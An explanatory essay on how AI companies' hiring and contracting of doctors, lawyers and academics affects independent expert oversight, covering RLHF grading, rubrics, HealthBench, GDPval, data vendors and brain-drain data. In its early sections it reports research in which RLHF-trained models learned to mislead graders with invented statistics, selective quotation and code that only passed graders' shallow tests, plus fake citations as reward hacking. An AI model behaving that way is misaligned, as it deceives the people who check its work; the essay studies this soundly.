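# Keeping expert oversight of AI independent when AI companies recruit the experts

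## What expert oversight of AI is and what makes it independent

In expert oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people trained in a field check AI systems, the answers they give and the claims companies make about them. For example, a doctor might review a chatbot's medical advice, or a mathematician might check a machine's proof. Some of these domain experts work for AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others work in universities, hospitals and public bodies, and everyone else relies on them to notice when a model or a company is wrong. AI companies now hire professors and pay tens of thousands of specialists to train and grade their models, and critics fear that this will weaken outside checking.

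### Where experts judge AI

Experts are involved when a company trains a model, when it tests the finished product, and when outsiders want to check its public statements.

A widely used training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Take a doctor whom an AI company pays to grade a medical chatbot. Her work enters the training like this:

1. The chatbot answers patients' questions, and the doctor and other graders score the answers or pick the better of two.
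2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores that the graders would give.
3. The chatbot produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the engineers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The doctor takes no part in the last step, because human grading of every trial answer would cost too much. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human grader approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training pushes up the reward model's score. If the doctor tends to overlook dosing errors in fluent answers, the reward model will probably overlook them too, and nothing in the training will discourage these errors.

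A single score also hides the reasons behind it, which is one attraction of the rubric: a list of criteria with points, which an expert writes and a person or another model then uses to grade answers. In their survey of the method, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, ask that the criteria be explicit, that they have a clear structure, that each stand apart from the others, and that different graders be able to check them and reach the same result. A rubric can serve as a training signal too. In the simplest version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried, each criterion *j* has a weight *w*, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

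score = Σ (wⱼ × cⱼ) ÷ Σ wⱼ

Suppose the doctor writes four criteria for a question about chest pain and uses the weights from that paper. The answer should tell the patient to call an ambulance (essential, 1.0), name the warning signs of a heart attack (important, 0.7), use plain language (optional, 0.3) and avoid false reassurance (a pitfall, 0.9). An answer that meets every criterion except the first scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. Whoever sets the weights is making a medical judgment about how much an answer should lose for not telling the patient to call an ambulance.

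Testing uses the same tool for a different purpose. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, scores a model's replies against criteria that physicians wrote. The company gets a score that may influence a release or appear in an announcement, but need not change the model. Outside review often begins with such a score. A doctor who had no part in the training might check whether the test cases resemble her own patients, ask the chatbot her own questions, or read the studies it cites. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the company that test its models, do this on a larger scale.

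### Why the grader's knowledge matters

A grader who cannot tell right answers from plausible ones may train a model to give merely plausible ones. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models that are small and old by present standards. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the output from before and after RLHF. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer, and the ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

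After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but graders accepted their wrong answers far more often. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The reading model began supporting wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotation. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests graders thought of, but still failed the full set. Graders spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model (558 seconds on average, against 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

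The graders were competent but rushed, and Wen and colleagues did not compare graders of different skill, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a specialist would have done. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of an imitation of human approval, the resulting models misled graders with wrong answers much less often. This suggests that the problem was the quality of the grading, which expertise and time ought to improve.

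Researchers who study persuasion and trust in advice have examined the problem separately, by studying the people being persuaded rather than how models are trained. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI adviser instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Students who didn't get that feedback could not tell the two apart, and followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Because the model was instructed to mislead people, the study is not evidence about RLHF, but it does suggest what a domain expert contributes. Most people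 ask chatbots about things they don't know, and nobody tells them afterwards whether the answer was right. A doctor reading medical advice can supply some of that feedback from her own knowledge.

Medical studies mostly show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants gave low-accuracy AI answers an average trust score of 4.06, about the same as the 3.85 for doctors' answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) showed replies from three chatbots to five physicians and ten laypeople. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. But the sample was tiny, and some of the gap may come from the questionnaires, since the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm while the laypeople rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding.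 *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers judging empathy in written conversations gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 measures.

In *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot advice on medical symptoms, lay participants often, though not always, recognised inaccurate advice. Experts' checks can also have gaps. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten domain experts who tested a system that answers questions about research papers. All ten checked its answers against the papers, but only one set out to check whether its citations were correct. This gap matters because, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced.

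### Four conditions of independence

A reviewer may know enough to find a fault without being free to look for it and report it. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives a reviewer a reason to favour one finding, whether or not the tie affects the result. For example, a doctor who grades a chatbot and owns shares in the company that makes it has a conflict even if every grade she gives is right.

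Independence is broader. It means freedom from the reviewed company in pay, appointment, access to information and the right to publish. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Kalkar and colleagues belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they also have a stake in this. The same doctor could meet some of the four conditions for independence but not others.

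Pay is the most visible pressure. If the company pays an expert by the hour and she hopes for more hours, a run of harsh grades may cost her money. A salary from her hospital removes that pressure.

Even an expert whom the company doesn't pay can depend on it for her appointment. Suppose the hospital pays her, but the company picked her from a list of candidates and can ask for somebody else next year. She still has a reason to be agreeable, and the company may have picked her because she seemed agreeable.

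Now suppose a regulator appoints her and she is paid with public money, but she sees only 200 conversations, all selected by the company. Her report may be honest but of little use. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding in such cases, so that a company gains nothing by withholding material.

Publication is the last step, and if the company controls it, the expert's independence in the earlier steps can be wasted. Suppose the doctor finds that the chatbot misses early signs of stroke, but her contract lets the company decide whether to disclose this. Companies do have trade secrets and security to protect, and Kalkar and colleagues accept confidentiality agreements for that purpose, but not agreements that let a company suppress important findings.

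Pay may not matter most, though it tends to get the most attention, perhaps because it is the easiest to disclose. A doctor on the company's payroll who can read every log and publish what she likes may well catch more problems than an unpaid doctor who can do neither.

### One expert and the expert pool

The expert pool, meaning everyone competent to judge a given kind of AI output or claim, can lose its independence even when no single contract does any harm. Suppose a country has 40 cardiologists who understand both heart-rhythm disorders and the software that detects them. If five have worked for AI companies, a regulator can easily find a reviewer without ties. If 36 have, the regulator must choose among four people, who may be busy, less able, or on bad terms with the company. Even if all 36 are honest, a strict rule against ties would exclude most of the people who know the subject,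 and a lax one would leave the public unsure whom to believe.

Something like this may already be true of the people who test the most capable models. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff and the evaluators whom companies contract. They also say that evaluators and company employees often move in the same circles and think alike about which risks matter. These ties would not appear in any register of payments.

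The worry about recruitment therefore contains several different claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- Experts leave. When a professor joins an AI company, the outside world loses a potential reviewer and her future students lose a teacher. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. The judgement of those who stay may be as sound as ever.
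- Payment shifts judgement. An expert who takes a company's money grades its models or reads its claims more kindly than she otherwise would, perhaps without noticing.
- Funding shifts topics. Researchers with company grants may report every result honestly and still drift towards the questions that the company likes. Checking their papers one by one would not reveal it.
- Contracts silence. The expert's opinion hasn't changed, but she has signed away the right to voice it or to use what she saw.
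- Job prospects deter. Someone who has never taken a cent from an AI company holds back criticism because she might apply there one day. Disclosure rules can't catch this, since there is nothing yet to disclose.

The remedies also differ. Better university salaries might keep some experts from leaving, but they would not help a contractor bound by a confidentiality clause.

### The case for letting companies recruit experts

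There is a serious case that recruitment does more good than harm. If the doctor turns the company down, somebody who knows less medicine may grade the chatbot instead, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows where weak grading can lead. Gunjal and colleagues offer some direct evidence that expert guidance improves the product. They trained a small model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training. The model scored 23.9% when the reward was a simple overall score, 32.0% with rubrics that an AI model wrote unaided, 34.8% with rubrics written by people, and 35.9% with rubrics that the AI model based on reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance.

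Gunjal and colleagues did this work at Scale AI, a data vendor (a firm that recruits experts and sells their work to AI companies), so the finding suits their employer. The gain also partly reflects skill at meeting rubrics, because HealthBench grades by rubric. The last two figures are as much evidence against mass recruitment as for it, because once good reference answers existed, having people write the rubrics as well brought no further improvement. Still, medical knowledge probably makes some difference to a medical chatbot, and patients who use one have an interest in doctors having helped to train it.

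The other half of the case is what experts learn inside AI companies. Chandar and Frazier note that OpenAI's researchers work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. They treat this as a concentration of power, but it also means that a former employee or contractor may know which tests a company runs, what records it keeps and where its models tend to fail, which an outsider might not think to ask about. That knowledge helps outside checking only if these experts leave the company and their contracts let them use it.

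## How AI companies contract experts to train and grade models

Most specialists who train and grade AI models are expert contractors who are paid by the hour or by the task and are not on an AI company's staff. AI companies usually find them through a data vendor such as Mercor, Surge AI or Handshake, which also manages their work. The effect of contract work on experts' independence is harder to judge than the effect of a job or a research grant, because most of the work happens in private and some contractors don't know which company they are working for.

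### From advertisement to finished task

The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of contractors for The Verge, according to Longreads. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of his feature, describes how Mercor recruited one of them, who goes by Katya. She had been a freelance reporter and then a content marketer, until AI took over much of that work. A LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her CV. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

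*Mercor*, Kim's analysis for the investment firm Contrary, describes the same procedure in more detail. The AI interview lasts 20 minutes, and candidates can retake it up to three times. Those who pass don't have to interview again for similar projects. Some roles also require a written exercise in which the candidate judges a model's answer against a rubric. Before starting work, contractors prove their identity, sign two agreements, file a tax form and set up payment.

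Katya then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already at work. Each of them wrote a question someone might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer, then a detailed rubric. Each task took hours. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. The introductory call for her next project was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She graded real conversations on whether the chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English.

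Other contractors review the material before the client gets it. According to Kim, each project also gives Mercor data on which contractors' ratings agree best with other people's, and its software uses such data to pick people for later projects. Agreement is a reasonable sign of care, but such a system could mistake a doctor for a poor grader when she is the only one to spot a dangerous answer.

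### How a rubric becomes a training signal

A computer can check whether a program runs, which is one reason models became good at programming early. There is no equally simple test for financial analysis or medical advice, so AI companies pay experts to write tests for them.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of OpenAI's medical test, works through an illustrative rubric. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes says that her doctor wants her to start insulin, and that she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. An answer earns points as follows:

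- explains why doctors prescribe insulin: +5
- tells her how to monitor her safety: +7
- addresses her fear of needles: +6
- tells her to consult her doctor about the dose: +4
- invents clinical information: −8
- is too technical: −2

A second AI model, the judge, checks separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the 22 positive points available.

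Now suppose that a company trains a model with this rubric. In one common method, the model answers the same question several times, the judge scores every answer, and the training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. With three answers, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Answer | Points | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: meets all four positive criteria | 22 | 1.00 | +0.21 |
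| B: like A, but ignores the fear of needles | 16 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| C: like A, but invents a statistic | 14 | 0.64 | −0.15 |

Training pushes the model towards A, away from C, and slightly away from B. If the physician had set the penalty for invented information at −4, answer C would have scored 0.82. Training would then penalize ignoring the patient's fear more than making up a fact. The physician writes the rubric once, and the company can keep applying it to new answers long after her contract ends.

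### The size of the market

Estimates of how many people do this work depend on whom they include. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". He was announcing in November 2026 that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion. Dzieza's feature quotes Mercor's figure of about 30,000 people working on its platform in a given week.

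Mercor's finances fit the lower number much better than five million. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts the company's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, puts contractors' share at about two-thirds, or roughly $410 million. Split among five million people, that is $82 each, about one hour's pay, so most of them have probably signed up and done little or no work.

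Mercor's payouts to contractors have grown quickly. Kim reports that in October 2025 the company paid more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, at an average of $85 an hour. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 implies average payouts of about $2.3 million a day. By June 2026 revenue was running at $2 billion a year, which would put payouts at around $3.7 million a day if the contractors' share had stayed the same.

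Hourly rates vary widely by profession and vendor. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives advertised rates of up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily count of vendors' advertisements, shows how much less some vendors offer for work in the same field. The figures below are each vendor's median advertised hourly rate in early December 2026.

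| Field | Highest-paying vendor | Lowest-paying vendor | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of the gap is probably because vendors recruit in different countries, and an advertised rate doesn't guarantee steady hours. Writers have earned less. The journalists in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) made $17 to $35 an hour on Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI.

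The money comes from very few customers. Makers of foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor expects the model makers' share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more to banks and other businesses. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has grown even faster from a smaller base. The Information put its annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026.

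Because of this concentration, a contractor who changes vendors may still be working for the same customer. A lawyer who works for Mercor one month and Surge AI the next may well be training the same company's model.

### HealthBench and GDPval

AI companies also use outside experts to build tests whose results they publish. Two of the best documented are OpenAI's HealthBench and GDPval, a test of office work.

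The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties on HealthBench. The doctors helped create the test conversations and roughly 48,000 criteria for grading answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model then scored the answers. To check its scoring, the researchers also had doctors review a large set of answers by hand, judging whether each answer met a particular criterion.

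In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these grades, which comprised 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance. Two graders who each marked "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed somewhat more often than chance would predict. OpenAI's model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

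Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of this disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, but real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Clearer test cases might therefore help more than stricter selection of graders.

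The 2.4% figure is mildly reassuring about independence, since the analysis would have revealed a few physicians who graded the company's models more leniently than the others did. But all the physicians took part in the same OpenAI project. If that tie had made them all slightly more lenient, the analysis couldn't have detected it, because there was no outside group for comparison.

In another result listed by Inspect Evals, physicians who answered the HealthBench questions without AI scored 0.13, those who had help from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. The rubric partly explains the low score without AI, since 39% of the criteria concern completeness and a doctor typing an answer will probably write less than a chatbot. The result is still awkward for expert oversight, because physicians working with the April 2025 models did not improve on the models'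 answers when graded against criteria written by other physicians.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with professionals recruited from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers, journalists and estate agents. Each needed at least four years of experience, and the average was 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one applicant in ten went on to contribute tasks to the full set.

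The experts turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished product such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet. A generalist first checked that each task met the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation as the expert then checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it, and a third reviewer sent it back for changes until it was good enough. Every task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. OpenAI's researchers drew most of the reviewers from the same group of experts, promoting those whose tasks they liked best.

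Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade 220 of the tasks by ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work for each. Agreement between two graders counted as 1 if they reached the same verdict, 0 if they reached opposite verdicts and 0.5 if only one called a tie. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders had tossed coins. An automated grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

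The automated grader agreed less with human experts when it judged work by OpenAI's own more capable models, a problem that the average agreement rate hides. The researchers connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. A company that replaces its expert graders with its own model may save money but get more biased grading.

The human grading in GDPval shows little sign of favouring OpenAI. The top-rated model was Claude Opus 4.1, from its rival Anthropic, whose work the experts rated as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, but they still rated a competitor's model highest, and OpenAI published the result. However, OpenAI chose the occupations, experts and tasks, so GDPval is evidence about how paid experts grade, not an example of independent review.

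It also gives an idea of how much expert time outside checking would take. Experts needed an average of 109 minutes to grade a piece of work for the first time, compared with 404 minutes to do the task themselves.

### Contracts, whistleblower law and university review

Mercor's contractors sign a Terms of Work agreement and a Confidentiality and IP Assignment Agreement, according to Kim. The second agreement's title suggests that contractors must keep the work secret and give up ownership of what they write, so a doctor probably could not reuse her rubric to publicly test the same company's chatbot. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* describes the non-disclosure agreements as "hefty".

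Kim names the agreements but doesn't quote them, and the wording matters a lot for independence. A confidentiality clause that covers only the client's documents and unreleased models would still let the doctor tell a newspaper that chatbots give bad advice about strokes. If the clause covers anything she learned on the project, she may have to keep quiet about a pattern she first noticed there. A cautious person who can't afford a lawyer will probably assume the wider reading applies.

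The same goes for working for competitors. A ban would be hard to apply to someone like Katya, who did not know whose model she was training, and vendors sell to rival AI companies. But those companies do care about a vendor's own ties to their rivals. Kim recounts that OpenAI and Google stopped using Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025.

Whistleblower laws give contractors little protection. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect a doctor who grades medical answers through a vendor, because she is not an employee and her work concerns everyday advice. In October 2025, contractors brought a class action in California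 arguing that Mercor and OpenAI should have treated them as employees. Even if they win, SB 53 would still not protect most graders, because their jobs do not involve the required safety work.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects contractors as well as employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself. All these protections require a suspected violation or, under SB 53, a catastrophic danger, so they may not cover an expert who reports that a chatbot handles strokes badly.

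Many universities provide another check by requiring staff to report outside work. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert AI Trainer at OpenAI* describes one case. Nathan C. Walker of Rutgers University was a paid adviser to OpenAI on First Amendment law, human rights and education between April 2024 and July 2025, and helped train models including its Deep Research tool. He disclosed the role to the university's conflict-of-interest office, which evaluated it. According to the lab, the work was unrelated to his duties at Rutgers and led to no conflict with the lab's research.

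Readers of Walker's later work on AI can now learn that the tie existed and when it ended, but not how much OpenAI paid. The finding of "no conflict" is narrower than it sounds, because past pay from OpenAI is still a tie for a scholar who writes about AI ethics. The procedure also works only for people whose employer has such an office, so a lawyer in private practice or an unemployed journalist has nobody to report a tie to.

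### Does contracting weaken independence?

The clearest evidence that it does is that some contractors don't feel free to speak under their own names. Katya and most of the other workers in Dzieza's feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Even a contractor who praised the pay to Advisor Perspectives declined to be named. Several of the journalists in Nieman Lab's article did describe their work for Outlier under their own names, but their accounts were mostly favourable.

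Contractors who hope for more paid hours have another reason to be cautious about criticising AI companies, because a vendor can drop them without explanation. How much this matters depends on what else they can earn. Foody says that some of Mercor's contractors keep their day jobs, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, and a surgeon with a hospital salary can afford to lose a few hours' grading. The loss would be harder for Cory Clark, a Philadelphia reporter and photojournalist. He told Nieman Lab that he had stopped looking for freelance assignments to work for Outlier, and he was recommending it to other journalists. If contracting does make people more careful about criticising AI companies, the effect is likely to be strongest in professions that are already short of work. Journalism is one of them, and its members might otherwise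 investigate those companies.

An expert may not know which AI companies she has worked for. If a regulator asked Katya whether she had ever worked for OpenAI, she could not truthfully answer yes or no. The vendor knows, but has promised its client confidentiality. This gap weakens any rule that relies on experts to declare their interests, because they can't declare ties they don't know about.

Most of the work is brief. Mercor's figures for October 2025 work out to about $50 a day per contractor, or around four hours a week at the average rate. Some contractors work far more and many work less, but a typical contractor has a much weaker financial tie than a salaried employee.

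Graders' pay also seldom depends on giving favourable grades. Companies have good reason to want honest grades, because training on flattering ones makes a model worse. Often the whole job is finding faults. The Outlier contributors who spoke to Nieman Lab spent much of their time catching invented facts and bad sources, and vendors advertise a median of $90 an hour in the United States for red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave. Secrecy about clients helps in one respect, since graders who don't know whose model they are judging can hardly favour it.

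Vendors don't profit from praising models either. Mercor publishes its own tests of professional work, called APEX, and Kim notes that when models do badly on them, demand grows for the experts Mercor supplies to fix the problem. If this incentive biases the tests at all, it probably makes them too harsh.

Together, these points make it unlikely that contracting corrupts the grading itself. Whether payment can shift an expert's judgement without her noticing is a separate question, which experiments have studied with paid experts in other fields. The greater risk is that experts report the faults they find only to the company, and the public never learns of them. A conscientious doctor may report fifty dangerous answers to a client in a month without mentioning any of them to anyone else.

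Kim and Nieman Lab describe the work but do not measure whether contractors later became less willing to criticise the companies they had worked for. A fair test would use vendors' lists of contractors and unsuccessful applicants to compare what similar experts from the two groups, who applied for the same projects, say in public about AI models.

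## How many experts leave universities for AI companies, and what follows

Payroll records show when a researcher leaves a university for a company, so economists can count these moves far better than they can count contract work. The fullest count is *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. Its data end before ChatGPT's release and cover no other fields. The evidence on the economists, mathematicians and philosophers whom AI companies have hired since then comes mostly from journalists.

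### Two decades of job records

Akcigit and colleagues started from a database of published papers that lists each author's name and institution. They searched Census Bureau files for people with that name living within about 50 miles of the institution, and kept those whose job records showed that it employed them within two years of the paper. They found a match for 63% of the author-paper pairs.

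Their definitions are broad. An AI researcher is anyone who has published most often in one of seven fields, including machine learning, computer vision and data science. PhD students count from their first paper. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, which includes hospitals and banks as well as Google.

By these definitions, the share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. But the number of academic AI researchers in the data also grew, from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500. Universities still produced most of the papers, as industry's share rose only from 27% to 32%. At least in AI research itself, the number of experts outside companies grew even while companies were recruiting them.

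The number of professors probably grew more slowly than that. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, and Akcigit and colleagues think this is probably because PhD students and adjunct teachers, who earn less, make up a larger share of the field than before. Regulators and courts are less likely to consult a PhD student than a professor, even one who knows a great deal about one kind of model.

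Most of the researchers who leave are young. Among academic AI researchers under 40, the share moving to industry each year rose from 3.1% at the start of the period to 6.6% in 2021. Among those aged 40 or over, it rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. Some of the younger group must be new PhDs taking a first job outside academia, which is normal and not much of a brain drain. Until 2021, then, universities lost few of the senior people who usually sit on review panels, but more of those who might have replaced them.

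After 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, the extra departures went to big, established firms. The share of under-40s moving each year to firms with more than 1,000 employees and 20 years in business rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other firms stayed flat. OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to count as established, so these figures mostly describe an earlier wave of hiring by older companies.

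Higher pay is an obvious reason to leave a university for industry. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The top 1% in academia went from $301,000 to $392,000. Most people face a much smaller gap. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. These figures leave out unexercised stock options and predate the largest offers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* mentions that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a package worth $250 million over four years.

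Access to computers and models also matters. According to OpenAI's own figures, cited by Chandar and Frazier, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the company's median researcher works. A professor who wants to study AI at that level may feel that she can't do it from a university, whatever it pays her.

### What researchers publish after they move

Akcigit and colleagues also asked what happens to researchers' output when they leave academia for industry. They compared researchers who left between 2004 and 2018 with others of the same age and field who changed jobs within academia in the same period. This is fairer than a comparison with researchers who stayed put, because both groups were willing to move.

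Relative to the comparison group, the leavers published 25% fewer papers in the year they moved, 49% fewer a year later, 59% fewer after two years and 65% fewer after three. They had averaged 2.09 papers a year before the move, so a 65% fall would leave them with about 0.7.

Patents rose by 530%, but from a low base. The researchers who left had averaged 0.06 patents a year, and the increase brought that to about 0.38. On average, they published about four fewer papers for every extra patent. The patent estimate is also very imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a doubling to an eighteenfold increase. Papers are more useful than patents for outside checking, because a paper can report that a method fails and other researchers can try to reproduce the result, whereas companies file patents to protect things they hope will work.

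Because the comparison is observational, it can't prove that the move caused leavers to publish less. Some may have left academia because they had grown tired of writing papers, and would have published less wherever they went. The two groups' output followed similar paths in the years before the move, which is evidence against a slow loss of interest but can't rule out a sudden one. The leavers already published less than the comparison group before the move (2.09 papers a year, against 3.39), so the average leaver was not an unusually prolific scholar.

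The estimate covers only people who spent at least four years in academia and then at least four in industry, so it leaves out a professor who spends two years at a company and goes back. Publishing is also not the same as oversight, because a company scientist can still referee a journal article, and a professor with a long list of papers may never have examined a commercial model.

Some researchers take company money without leaving their universities. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of income from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both figures hardly changed among scientists in general. These numbers are too low, as Akcigit and colleagues acknowledge, because their data include wages but usually not consulting or contract fees. A professor who grades answers for a data vendor as an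 independent contractor would appear in the data as a full-time academic with no outside income.

According to Akcigit and colleagues, Jurowetzki and colleagues found in 2025 that scholars who move to industry produce less novel work. If so, counting papers understates the loss, because the papers these scholars still publish are less likely to open a new line of inquiry. Gofman and Jin reported in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Finance* that after AI professors left a university, its students founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Their preferred explanation was that the students had learned less about AI. Reviewing an AI company is very different from founding one, but students who learn less about AI will probably be worse at that too.

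### The hires of 2026

In 2026 AI companies recruited prominent scholars from outside computer science. In July, Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, published in The Washington Post, that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economists since May, all of whom study how AI affects jobs. Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. The same month, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Tiku writes that companies have also recruited from philosophy and public policy departments to work on the possible consequences of the industry's rapid growth.

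Computer scientists are still leaving too. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张雅琦, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both went to Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind in March. Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley said that departures had risen sharply in 2026. Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, worried mainly about open models, which anyone can download and examine. Before Koyejo left Stanford, one of his PhD students had built a well-regarded open model called Marin 32B.

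Law360's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal* describes dozens of attorneys who left top firms in 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI, the legal software company Harvey and others, often for non-legal jobs. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Business, told Business Insider that she worried about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

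Most of these reports name individuals rather than count departures, so they can't show whether the overall rate has changed since 2021. At the 2021 rate of 3.4% a year, about 400 out of 12,000 academic AI researchers would leave each year. Half a dozen famous researchers add little to that number. They stand out because they are senior, and senior academics used to stay at universities.

A departure also matters more when few people could take over the work. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so courts and regulators would hardly be affected if fifty of them joined AI companies. Very few economists have spent years studying how highly advanced AI would affect wages and growth, and AI companies hired three of the best known within about three months. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's impact on workers, told Tiku that there "isn't an endless bench" of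 experts who understand the technology and have the public's trust. She also expected the new hires to press their employers to release more data, which would help the economists who remain outside.

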